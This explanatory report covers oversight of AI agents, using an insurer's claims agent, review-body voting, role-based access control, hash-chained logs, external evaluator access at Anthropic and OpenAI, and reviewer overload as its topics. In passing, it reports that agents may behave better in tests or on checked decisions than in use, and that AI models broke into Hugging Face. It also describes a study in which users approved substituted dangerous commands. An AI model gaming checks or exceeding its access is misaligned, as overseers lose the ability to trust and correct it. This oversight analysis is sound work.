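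Copying can make a unanimous approval even less trustworthy than a majority one. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests are for bad systems. With copying, a majority rule approves about 64 good systems and 4 bad ones, so 6.0% of its approvals are bad. A unanimity rule approves about 26 good systems and just under 2 bad ones, so 6.5% of its approvals are bad. Requiring unanimity therefore rejects many more good systems without making the approved ones safer on average. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule that freed the accused if every judge voted guilty, on the reasoning that a court where nobody could find an argument for the defence had stopped looking for one.

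The 70% and 30% figures are assumptions, and real reviewers will be better on some requests than on others. The calculation also depends on reviewers being right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. That could happen when an agent behaves better in tests than in use, because careful reviewers who trust the test results would all be misled.

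### Writing before talking

Because copying does so much damage, each reviewer should write down a judgement and the reasons for it before learning what the others think. The secretary then reveals all the judgements at once, and the members discuss them and vote. This stops the chair from setting the group's opinion by speaking first, and a junior member who has already written "refuse" has to explain a change of mind instead of staying quiet.

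Discussion is still worthwhile, because one member may know something the others don't. If the security engineer has found that the agent can reach the payroll system, a vote without discussion would count her finding as one objection out of five. A discussion lets her show the evidence and change the other four votes.

Keeping both the first judgements and the final votes lets the organisation check later whether members copied one another. If the first judgements are often split but the final votes are almost always unanimous, members are either persuading one another or giving in, and their written reasons should help to show which. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly demand that any challenge be entered in the record of a decision before the decision happens. A challenge added later proves only that the body heard the objection. They consider the number of decisions that changed after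 a challenge the most informative measure of control.

Having reviewers write separately doesn't help if they all rely on the same misleading file. The three officials who must all approve an American autonomous weapon get their cases from a single working group, so they may share its mistakes even if they never influence one another. Reviewers should therefore have different sources. At the insurer, one reviewer could run the agent on claims she chooses, another could read recent complaints, and a third could talk to the people who would have to stop the agent.

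### Advisory or binding power

An external body can make binding decisions if the contract provides for them, but if the company disobeys, the body can usually obtain damages at most. Schuett and colleagues think that binding decisions make a board more effective, but in 2023 Meta's was the only ethics board they knew of that could make them. Strong powers are also unusual for risk committees of the board of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether such a committee oversees decisions, and nine scored 10% or less. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was one of the exceptions because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee.

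Most review bodies therefore only advise. Axon's AI ethics board influenced the company but could not block its decisions. For several years, Axon followed much of the board's advice. It kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would have used only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also set out what controls a trial would need.

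On 2 June, shortly after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and activate them through constant AI surveillance. The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged the chief executive to consult the board first, as its operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022) reported that Axon halted the plan the same day.

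The resignations achieved what the vote had not, but members can resign only once. Axon later created a new council to advise on a limited number of products, and by 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones. Binding votes might not have prevented the crisis, because the board never got to vote on the school plan. The board had no way to enforce the company's duty to consult it. A contract could enforce that duty by forbidding the company to announce or sell certain kinds of product until the board has reported on them.

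The West Midlands committee advises the chief constable, who makes the decision. It can recommend approving a project, with or without minor or major amendments, or rejecting it, or it can ask for more information. It can also recommend continuing or changing a project that is already running. After members questioned the offender model, the data scientists removed records of police searches that had found nothing. The committee also repeatedly objected to a national project that was supposed to predict, with 54% accuracy, whether someone would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. The developers then found an error in the code, and the real accuracy was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

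Oswald and colleagues found that neither the minutes nor any other published document systematically records what happened after each recommendation, so the public cannot tell how often the force follows the committee's advice. One police interviewee could not recall ignoring any recommendation. A committee member thought that some revisions had not addressed the problem, and another could not see whether the advice made a difference. The favourable accounts deserve some caution because Oswald chairs the committee and 16 of the 26 interviewees belonged to it or worked with the police. The named projects are better evidence because briefing papers confirm that the search records were removed.

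Advice can also turn into a veto without anyone deciding that it should. A police interviewee complained that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for committee permission they did not need. The committee could then block a tool without being responsible for the consequences of the delay.

One possible compromise is to follow Sweden's Council on Legislation, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a model. Its senior judges give an opinion on a bill before parliament votes. They cannot stop the bill, but parliament and the public can read their opinion. The insurer can go further, because its chief risk officer can already hold up the agent by taking an objection to the board. If the chief operating officer rejected the review body's advice to refuse, he would have to answer it in writing, and the chief risk officer would take the dispute to the board in the same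 way.

### The EU's two-person check

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to check a remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database, before an organisation acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification. Because people must approve each action, such identifications stay out of the highest tier of autonomy.

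*Article 14* also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Because the exception has to rest on law, a police force cannot exempt itself just because it is short of staff. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so a broad national exemption would remove much of the rule's value.

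The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 27 July, delayed the requirements for this group of high-risk systems. The two-person check will not apply until 2 December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* confirms. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

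How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two work independently. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they work independently, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second sees the first's answer and simply accepts it 30% of the time, both will confirm 3.7 in a hundred. That is still better than one checker, but most of the remaining errors come from copying. Requiring both to confirm a match also means missing more true ones. If each person recognises 90% of true matches, two independent people will both confirm only 81%.

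These figures are arithmetic and do not measure how real officers behave. They also leave out two effects that could make the second check less useful. Both people see the same blurred image next to the same confident suggestion from the software, so they may make the same mistake. Each may also take less care because the other is checking too. An organisation can test whether this happens by giving its checkers some matches it knows to be false, first alone and then in pairs. The requirement of separate verification does not expressly require hiding the first person's answer from the second, but an organisation that wants the full benefit should do so.

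### One request, from file to withdrawal

The insurer's review body has five members: a claims specialist from the car insurance department, a statistician, a security engineer, a lawyer and the adviser from the consumer charity. The head of household claims asks permission to let the agent decide claims of up to $5,000.

The request file states the six terms of a standing approval, from the permitted acts to the expiry date, and includes the test results and a list of what nobody has tested. In the tests, the agent decided 3,000 old claims, and experienced staff judged 30 of its decisions (1%) wrong. The secretary checks that the file is complete and that no reviewer has a conflict of interest. After that, the claims department can add to the file but not replace anything in it.

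**Separate assessments.** Each member has a week to write a judgement, the main reason for it, and the fact that would change their mind. Three would approve the agent. The statistician would not, because she looked at refusals separately from payments and found that 12 of the 200 refusals in the 3,000 test decisions were wrong, which is 6%. At 400 claims a day, the agent would refuse about 27 people, one or two of whom would have a valid claim. The consumer adviser would also reject the request, because she worries about customers who abandon a claim when the agent asks for more documents.

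At the meeting, the secretary shows everyone the five judgements, and they start by discussing where those judgements differ. The head of claims answers questions and then leaves. In the West Midlands, the data scientists also leave before the committee deliberates, and have sometimes misunderstood its concerns when reading the minutes. Oswald and colleagues suggest inviting them back at the end to hear the recommendations and the reasons, as the insurer does with its head of claims.

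**Conditions.** The members vote 4–1 to recommend approval if a staff member confirms every refusal before it goes out. With 27 refusals a day, one person can do this properly. Payments stay in the highest tier, and refusals drop to a lower one. A useful condition is specific enough for someone else to check. "Monitor refusals closely" would be too vague to enforce, so the body names the manager responsible for confirming refusals and has the payment software block any unconfirmed refusal.

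**Written dissent.** The consumer adviser votes against approving the agent because the condition does not cover requests for documents, which can have the same effect as a refusal without appearing in the figures. In her written dissent, she proposes testing this by comparing how many customers abandon a claim after the agent requests documents with how many do so after staff request them. The chief operating officer must answer her in writing before signing. He approves the agent without changing the condition, but agrees to collect these figures and to reopen the case if the agent's abandonment rate is more than a quarter above the staff's. The chief risk officer does not object.

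Approval expires after six months. If the claims department has not applied for renewal by then, the agent stops and staff take over. Renewal requires evidence from real claims as well as the original tests, because a second review of the tests alone would only repeat the first.

The approval already lapses if the agent or the policies it handles change. The body also requires a new review if the error rate in the weekly sample of payments exceeds 2%. The West Midlands committee had no fixed arrangement like this. Members said they rarely learned what happened to a tool after they had approved it, and Oswald and colleagues recommend agreeing for each project which events will trigger another review.

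**Withdrawal.** After four months, 9% of customers abandon their claims when staff ask for documents, compared with 15% when the agent asks. This is well above the agreed limit, so the case returns to the review body. The members read some of the agent's messages and find that it often asks for receipts the policy does not require. They advise withdrawing its permission to ask for documents, and the chief operating officer does so that afternoon. The agent still pays simple claims. Staff take over its open requests and write to everyone who abandoned a claim after it asked for documents, because withdrawing the permission does not help those customers.

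## Who may see, write and change the records of an approval?

The insurer caught the problem with document requests because the consumer adviser's dissent stayed on file and staff kept counting abandoned claims. The head of household claims, whose costs the agent was cutting, might have preferred to have neither the dissent nor the count on record. An organisation that gives a standing approval therefore has to decide who may read the records behind it, who may add to them, and whether anyone may alter them.

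The insurer keeps eight kinds of governance record on the agent. The request contains the proposed limits and the test results. The risk team writes a risk assessment, and each member of the review body writes an opinion. The chief operating officer's decision sets the conditions, and any waiver of a usual requirement is a separate decision with its own reasons. Once the agent starts work, software logs its acts and staff report incidents. The eighth kind of record covers stop orders and withdrawals.

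If all the records of an approval were kept in a shared folder, a reviewer could read her colleagues' opinions before writing her own, and the claims department could replace an awkward test result the night before the meeting.

### Roles, permissions and sessions

The usual way to prevent this is role-based access control, which gives people permissions only through the roles they hold. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), of the US standards institute NIST, set out the idea in *Role-Based Access Controls*. Many systems of the time let a file's owner decide who else could use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees mostly don't own the information they handle, so access should depend on their job. Under their rules, a person can perform an operation only while acting in a role they are entitled to, and only if that role covers the operation.

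Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, put this into set notation, and the American standard INCITS 359 has a similar core. The model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A permission is the right to perform an operation on an object, such as adding an opinion to a request. A session is a period of work in which a user has switched on some of their roles. Two relations connect the first three sets:

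- UA ⊆ U × R, the list of which users hold which roles
- PA ⊆ P × R, the list of which permissions belong to which roles

Each session s has one user, user(s), who can switch on only roles that UA gives them:

roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}

The user can then do whatever those active roles permit:

permissions(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)}

Users get permissions only through roles, which makes mistakes easier to find. Without roles, an insurer with 40 people and 30 permissions might have to track up to 1,200 individual grants. With eight roles, it has at most 240 links between roles and permissions, plus one entry for each role a person holds. When the statistician leaves, deleting her role memberships removes all her access.

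Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. The claims agent needs its own account and role. If it worked through a clerk's account, nobody could tell from the log which decisions were the clerk's.

Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. If r₁ ≥ r₂, then r₁ has every permission of r₂. For example, the insurer's chief auditor could inherit all of an auditor's permissions. Inheritance passes down a chain of roles, no two different roles can each be senior to the other, and many pairs of roles are unrelated. Copying the organisation chart can give senior staff permissions they should not have. The chief operating officer is senior to the head of claims, so he would inherit the right to submit requests and could then approve his own. For such cases, Sandhu and colleagues suggest private roles,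 whose permissions no senior role inherits.

### Separation of duties between roles

Separation of duties bars one person from carrying out two steps that are meant to check each other. INCITS 359 defines a static and a dynamic form. A static rule consists of a set of roles and a number n of at least 2, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. With the set {requester, reviewer, approver} and n = 2, nobody at the insurer can hold more than one of these roles. Inherited roles count too under the standard, so the rule would expose the badly drawn hierarchy above.

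A dynamic rule has the same form but restricts which roles a person may have active at the same time. Someone may hold both the requester and reviewer roles but be unable to activate both in one session.

The static rule is safer but can be impractical. The car insurance specialist on the insurer's review body may well want an agent for car claims next year, and would have to leave the body before requesting one. A small company could run out of people to fill both roles.

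The table below gives one workable set of permissions for the claims agent. "A" means the role can add entries, "R" means it can read them, "L" means it can read them only after every reviewer has written an opinion, and "Q" means it can read them on a formal request. The risk team counts as a reviewer.

| Record | Requester | Reviewer | Approver | Operator | Auditor | Administrator | Regulator | AI agent |
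|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and test results | A, R | R | R | – | R | – | Q | – |
| Risk assessment | R | A, R | R | – | R | – | Q | – |
| Reviewers' opinions | – | A, L | L | – | R | – | Q | – |
| Decision and conditions | R | R | A, R | R | R | R | Q | R (own limits) |
| Waivers | R | R | A, R | R | R | R | Q | – |
| Logs of the agent's acts | R | R | R | R | R | – | Q | – |
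| Incident reports | A, R | A, R | A, R | A, R | A, R | A | Q | A |
| Stop orders and withdrawals | R | R | A, R | A, R | R | R | Q | – |

No role can change or delete an entry. Anyone who makes a mistake adds a correction, and both versions stay on file.

The agent cannot write its own log. The payment system records each payment as it happens, because an agent recording its own actions could omit some or describe them wrongly. The agent can report an incident, since doing so has no downside and might help. It can read its own limits, but not the test claims or the plan for sampling its decisions, because an agent that knew which decisions staff would check might do better on those than on the rest.

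The requester cannot see individual opinions either, and learns the reasons from the decision. This rule is debatable because it protects reviewers from a colleague they may have to work with for years, but makes it harder for the claims department to respond to a specific mistake in an opinion. The head of claims takes questions at the meeting, which partly makes up for that.

### The same person on the same case

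Suppose the insurer chooses the dynamic rule so that the car specialist can stay on the review body. On Monday, the specialist logs in as a requester and submits the car agent for review. On Tuesday, the specialist logs in as a reviewer and writes a strongly favorable opinion of it. The system detects no violation, because the two roles were never active in the same session and each act was proper for the role used.

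Roles cannot catch this because they describe what a person may do in general, and the conflict concerns one case. The system also has to check who has already done what on that case. Let C be the set of pairs of acts that one person may not perform on the same case, such as requesting and reviewing. The system should let user u perform act a on case x only if

1. one of u's active roles permits a, and
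2. u has performed no earlier act b on x for which (a, b) is in C.

*Separation of Duty in Role-based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes several rules of this kind. The specialist can now request the car agent and review the household one, but not review both. The insurer gets most of the static rule's protection without finding a new specialist.

When the claims department resubmits a request, the earlier history has to carry over. Otherwise the system treats the request as a new case, and the person who wrote the first version can review the second. If the specialist's AI assistant drafts the request under its own account, the system should count the specialist as the requester. Two colleagues who always review each other's requests will pass the check every time, although an auditor who reads the history could spot the pattern.

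### Append-only storage and hash chains

A check on past acts is reliable only if the record of them is accurate. Append-only storage prevents ordinary users from changing old entries while still letting them add new ones. Someone who controls the storage itself could still alter the record, so the insurer also needs a way to detect tampering.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, usually 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and the designers aim to make it infeasible to construct a different file that gives it too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

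h₁ = hash(e₁), and hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ) for every later entry

Here eᵢ is the entry and ‖ means joining two strings. If someone alters the fourth of ten entries, every hash from h₄ to h₁₀ changes. An auditor who holds a genuine copy of h₁₀ can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

The auditor's copy is essential because a person who controls the whole log can alter the fourth entry, recompute all the later hashes and produce a consistent chain. They can also cut off the end, because the first 850 entries of a 900-entry chain still form a valid chain. The insurer should therefore send the newest hash every evening to its auditors and to someone outside the company. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) showed how linking documents in this way makes them hard to backdate. In 1995, a company built on this work began printing such hashes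 in *The New York Times*, where anyone with an old copy can check them. Entries made since the last outside copy, up to a day's worth, remain open to tampering.

A matching chain proves that the entries and their order haven't changed since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entries were true. If a clerk writes that a customer withdrew a claim when the customer gave up, the chain preserves the error. It also cannot reveal an incident that nobody reported. To show who wrote an entry, the insurer needs digital signatures, and even a signature shows only which account or key someone used.

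Permanent storage also conflicts with privacy law, which may require the insurer to delete a customer's details. One solution is to encrypt the details, put only the encrypted version in the chain and later destroy the key. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the customer's details. Researchers have also broken hash functions that were once standard, including MD5 and SHA-1, so a record that has to last ten years needs a way to move to a newer function.

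### Administrators and emergency access

Administrators create accounts, assign roles and run the machines that store the records. The table lets them read very little, but an administrator who controls the database can often bypass its limits, for example by giving themselves the auditor role for ten minutes.

In Revision 5 of NIST's SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, control AC-5 requires organisations to identify the duties they need to separate and to set access accordingly. Its guidance is that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. Control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when any of these happens. Optional additions to AU-9 include write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection, and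 a rule that two people must agree before anyone moves or deletes audit records.

The insurer should therefore send its log of administrators' actions to a system run by a different team. That system should record any change to a role or pause in logging before it takes effect. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator would start by turning off the log.

The access rules need a planned exception for emergencies. If the claims system fails at night, the engineer on call may need access that the role doesn't include, and the agent could keep paying wrong claims for hours while the engineer waits for approval. The system can grant the access immediately for, say, two hours, alert a second person and send a log of everything the engineer does to the separate system. Someone outside the engineer's team then reads that log the next working day. Stopping the agent should never require emergency access,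 because the named person on each shift already has the power to do it.

The most senior people are the hardest to restrict. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research in fields such as AI, developers should have controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on using AI. Its own plans include central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems. Anyone who could edit these logs, or retrain the systems that search them, would have unusual power over the company.

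### When permissions drift and roles multiply

Permissions tend to accumulate. Suppose the statistician spends two months helping the claims department with tests and gets the requester role so that she can upload results. When she returns to the review body, her extra role inconveniences nobody, so nobody removes it. After a few years, people hold roles from their past jobs as well as their present ones. Agents accumulate permissions in the same way when someone connects a tool for one task and leaves it connected.

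The normal remedy is to review regularly who has access to what, and SP 800-53 calls for such reviews. In most cases, a better first step is to give temporary roles an end date. Access then ends unless somebody asks for it again, just as the claims agent's approval lapses after six months.

Roles can also multiply. The insurer's eight roles are easy to manage for one agent. But if the insurer works in six lines of business and four countries, and wants a car reviewer in Spain to see only Spanish car cases, it needs up to 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 roles. Dividing these by three bands of claim size would make 576. Many of these roles would have one member or none, and administrators would give people slightly wrong roles because they were close enough.

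Attribute-based access control replaces most of these roles with a rule. The system compares facts about the person, the record and the situation. For example, a rule can let reviewers read a request if it matches their country and line of business and they did not write it. This one rule covers every country and line of business. Rules can also include conditions that are hard to express with roles, such as the time of day or whether a case is still open.

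But attributes make access harder to predict. An auditor can list everyone whose role lets them read a file, but when access depends on attributes, the auditor has to run the rules for each person and rely on the personnel database being right. An employee whose department is out of date there silently gets the wrong access. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes a compromise in which roles set the most a person may do and attributes can only narrow it. That looks like the best choice for the insurer, because a mistake in an attribute might let a Spanish reviewer read a French case but could not give a reviewer the power to approve one.

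### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs from systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. For remote biometric identification, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The record of who verified the result would let an investigator check whether two people carried out the two-person check.

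Providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it, must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Providers must also keep the technical documentation and certain other documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must give the authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. Like the two-person check, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

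Because of the gap between six months and ten years, someone who investigates a wrongful decision after three years may find a full description of how the system should have worked but no record of what it did.

The insurer's agent probably falls outside these rules, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not household claims. Six months would be too short to keep its logs anyway. The insurer should keep the log of each claim for as long as the customer can still complain or sue, then delete the personal details and keep the error rates. It should keep the request, opinions and decision longer, since they are small, contain little about customers and show why the agent had its powers.

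### Who may see the evidence

So far, most of the people reading the records work for the insurer, but customers and the public also have a reason to know how the agent gets its powers. The insurer could publish the limits, the error rate, the number of waivers and any withdrawals. It would have to withhold customers' details, as well as the signs of fraud it looks for, which fraudsters would also read. But the insurer could call almost anything sensitive, and the manager who decides what is secret may also be the one who fears embarrassment.

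AI companies have the same conflict in a more serious form. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact parts of its Risk Reports to meet legal duties, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

The main internal safeguard is that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with minimal redactions. If the public version left out something essential, those 200 people could notice and report it anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This is a good idea, because a secret is much harder to misuse when so many people know it. But the policy has no rule for choosing the 200, and they all depend on Anthropic for their jobs. They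 could say that the public report was misleading, but they might not be free to publish the facts that prove it.

Outside reviewers can check what a company redacts from its public reports. When Anthropic commissions an outside review under its policy, it removes from the reviewer's copy only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewer judges the public redactions on their scope, the reasons given, the balance between company and public interests, and whether they affect any disagreement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied these criteria when it reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

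### METR at Anthropic

METR has worked at Anthropic under more than one set of terms. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The researchers could still publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose whether those conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. They also included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

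Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety argument, but it also supports the company's commercial interest.

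The private evidence changed what outsiders learned. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't check most of the evidence for this last judgement.

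Anthropic announced a separate arrangement in October. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

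Anthropic is building three tiers of access around this arrangement. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access.

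These tiers are roles, but they govern the right to tell others what one has read, which the insurer's table leaves out. Access control can stop a person from reading a file, but once they have read it, only a contract limits what they may publish. The stricter that contract is, the less useful their reading is to anyone else.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Under its older practice, OpenAI largely controlled the publication of outside testers' findings. It said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and that it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

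In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wanted evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports.

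OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They differ a good deal in what they may see. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the terms that thezvi quotes.

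| Assessor | Task | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Four months; selected models, training data, intervention records and flagged behaviour | OpenAI must confirm facts from staff conversations unless Apollo can establish them independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, its transcripts and monitoring records | One run only in the first phase |
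| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a few models, selected tests and safety case documents | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs from inside the model | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under its rule on conversations, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it, such as that staff ignored an alert, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere, such as in a monitoring log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from gossip, but it makes access to the logs far more useful than access to people. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

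Transluce's terms have the best arrangement for disputes. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests it made and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. That committee also gets the full report, including anything removed from the public version. OpenAI still approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

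Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly will probably not use that route. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

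None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This is a more serious gap for the question of who approves what. The assessors will study models, tests and monitors, and some will see safety cases, but nobody is assigned to examine who approved a model, on what advice and with what conditions. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may come closer to this, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its decisions to release models.

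Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that even generous private access can be enough. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accounting has settled methods. Researchers have no such methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion rests heavily on personal judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot challenge that judgement or use the evidence to develop better standards. This argument is persuasive for evidence about how models behave, but less so for training methods that would help a rival build a more dangerous model. For those methods, review by a second and third evaluator with full access would be a reasonable substitute for publication.

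Reviewers also need time to use their access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days on site to investigate, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The three had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

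## How many cases can reviewers handle?

The three researchers at OpenAI could have read everything carefully and finished late instead of leaving much of the analysis to AI agents. Reviewer overload, in which cases arrive faster than reviewers can examine them properly, can therefore delay decisions and reduce the attention each case gets. Managers usually notice the delay first, because people complain about waiting but rarely about an approval that came too quickly.

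### Delay

Suppose the claims agent does well and other departments at the insurer start asking for agents of their own. The review body can examine 10 requests a week on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a request's arrival to its decision is

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per week. Multiplying this time by the arrivals gives the average number of open requests.

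| Requests arriving per week | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

From the top row to the bottom one, the workload rises by 24% and the delay becomes 20 times as long. The delay grows so much because requests arrive unevenly. In a quiet week, reviewers can't work ahead, so some of their time goes unused. After a busy week, they can clear the backlog only with their spare capacity, which at 9.9 arrivals a week is a tenth of a case a week.

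The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the body handles one request at a time. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting, and that the arrival and review rates stay the same long enough for the average to settle. Real review bodies break all of these assumptions to some degree. If every review took equally long, the mean time at 9.5 arrivals would be about one week instead of two. A committee that meets monthly adds further delay. At 9.9 arrivals the average would take decades to settle, so in practice the insurer would see the queue keep growing. If 11 requests arrived each week, the average would never settle, because the backlog would grow by about 52 requests a year. The exact figures matter less than the general point that a review body needs spare capacity, even when it looks wasteful.

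### Attention

Suppose the reviewers have 20 hours a week to check individual decisions that the agent has referred to them. They can spend 30 minutes on each case if there are 40, but only three minutes if there are 400. In half an hour, a claims specialist can read the policy, look at the photographs and compare them with what the customer wrote. If she has three minutes, she can only read the agent's summary and decide whether it sounds reasonable, so she will miss any mistake that doesn't show in the summary.

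Reviewers can reduce delays by examining each request less thoroughly, often without anyone deciding that they should. A body that spends two hours on each request can examine 10 in a 20-hour week. If it cuts each review by 12 minutes, its capacity rises to about 11. With an average of 9.9 requests arriving each week, the mean time to a decision then falls from ten weeks to less than one. The cut seems small compared with that improvement, and nobody outside the body can see it. If arrivals reach 11 a week the next year, reviewers can use the same argument to justify cutting another 12 minutes.

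### What happens when people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide the best recent data, because they can ask one person for permission hundreds of times in a working session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for single actions. This proves little by itself, since most of the requests are harmless. But when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. People may review one plan more carefully than a hundred small requests, though it is also easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a line of code.

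A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

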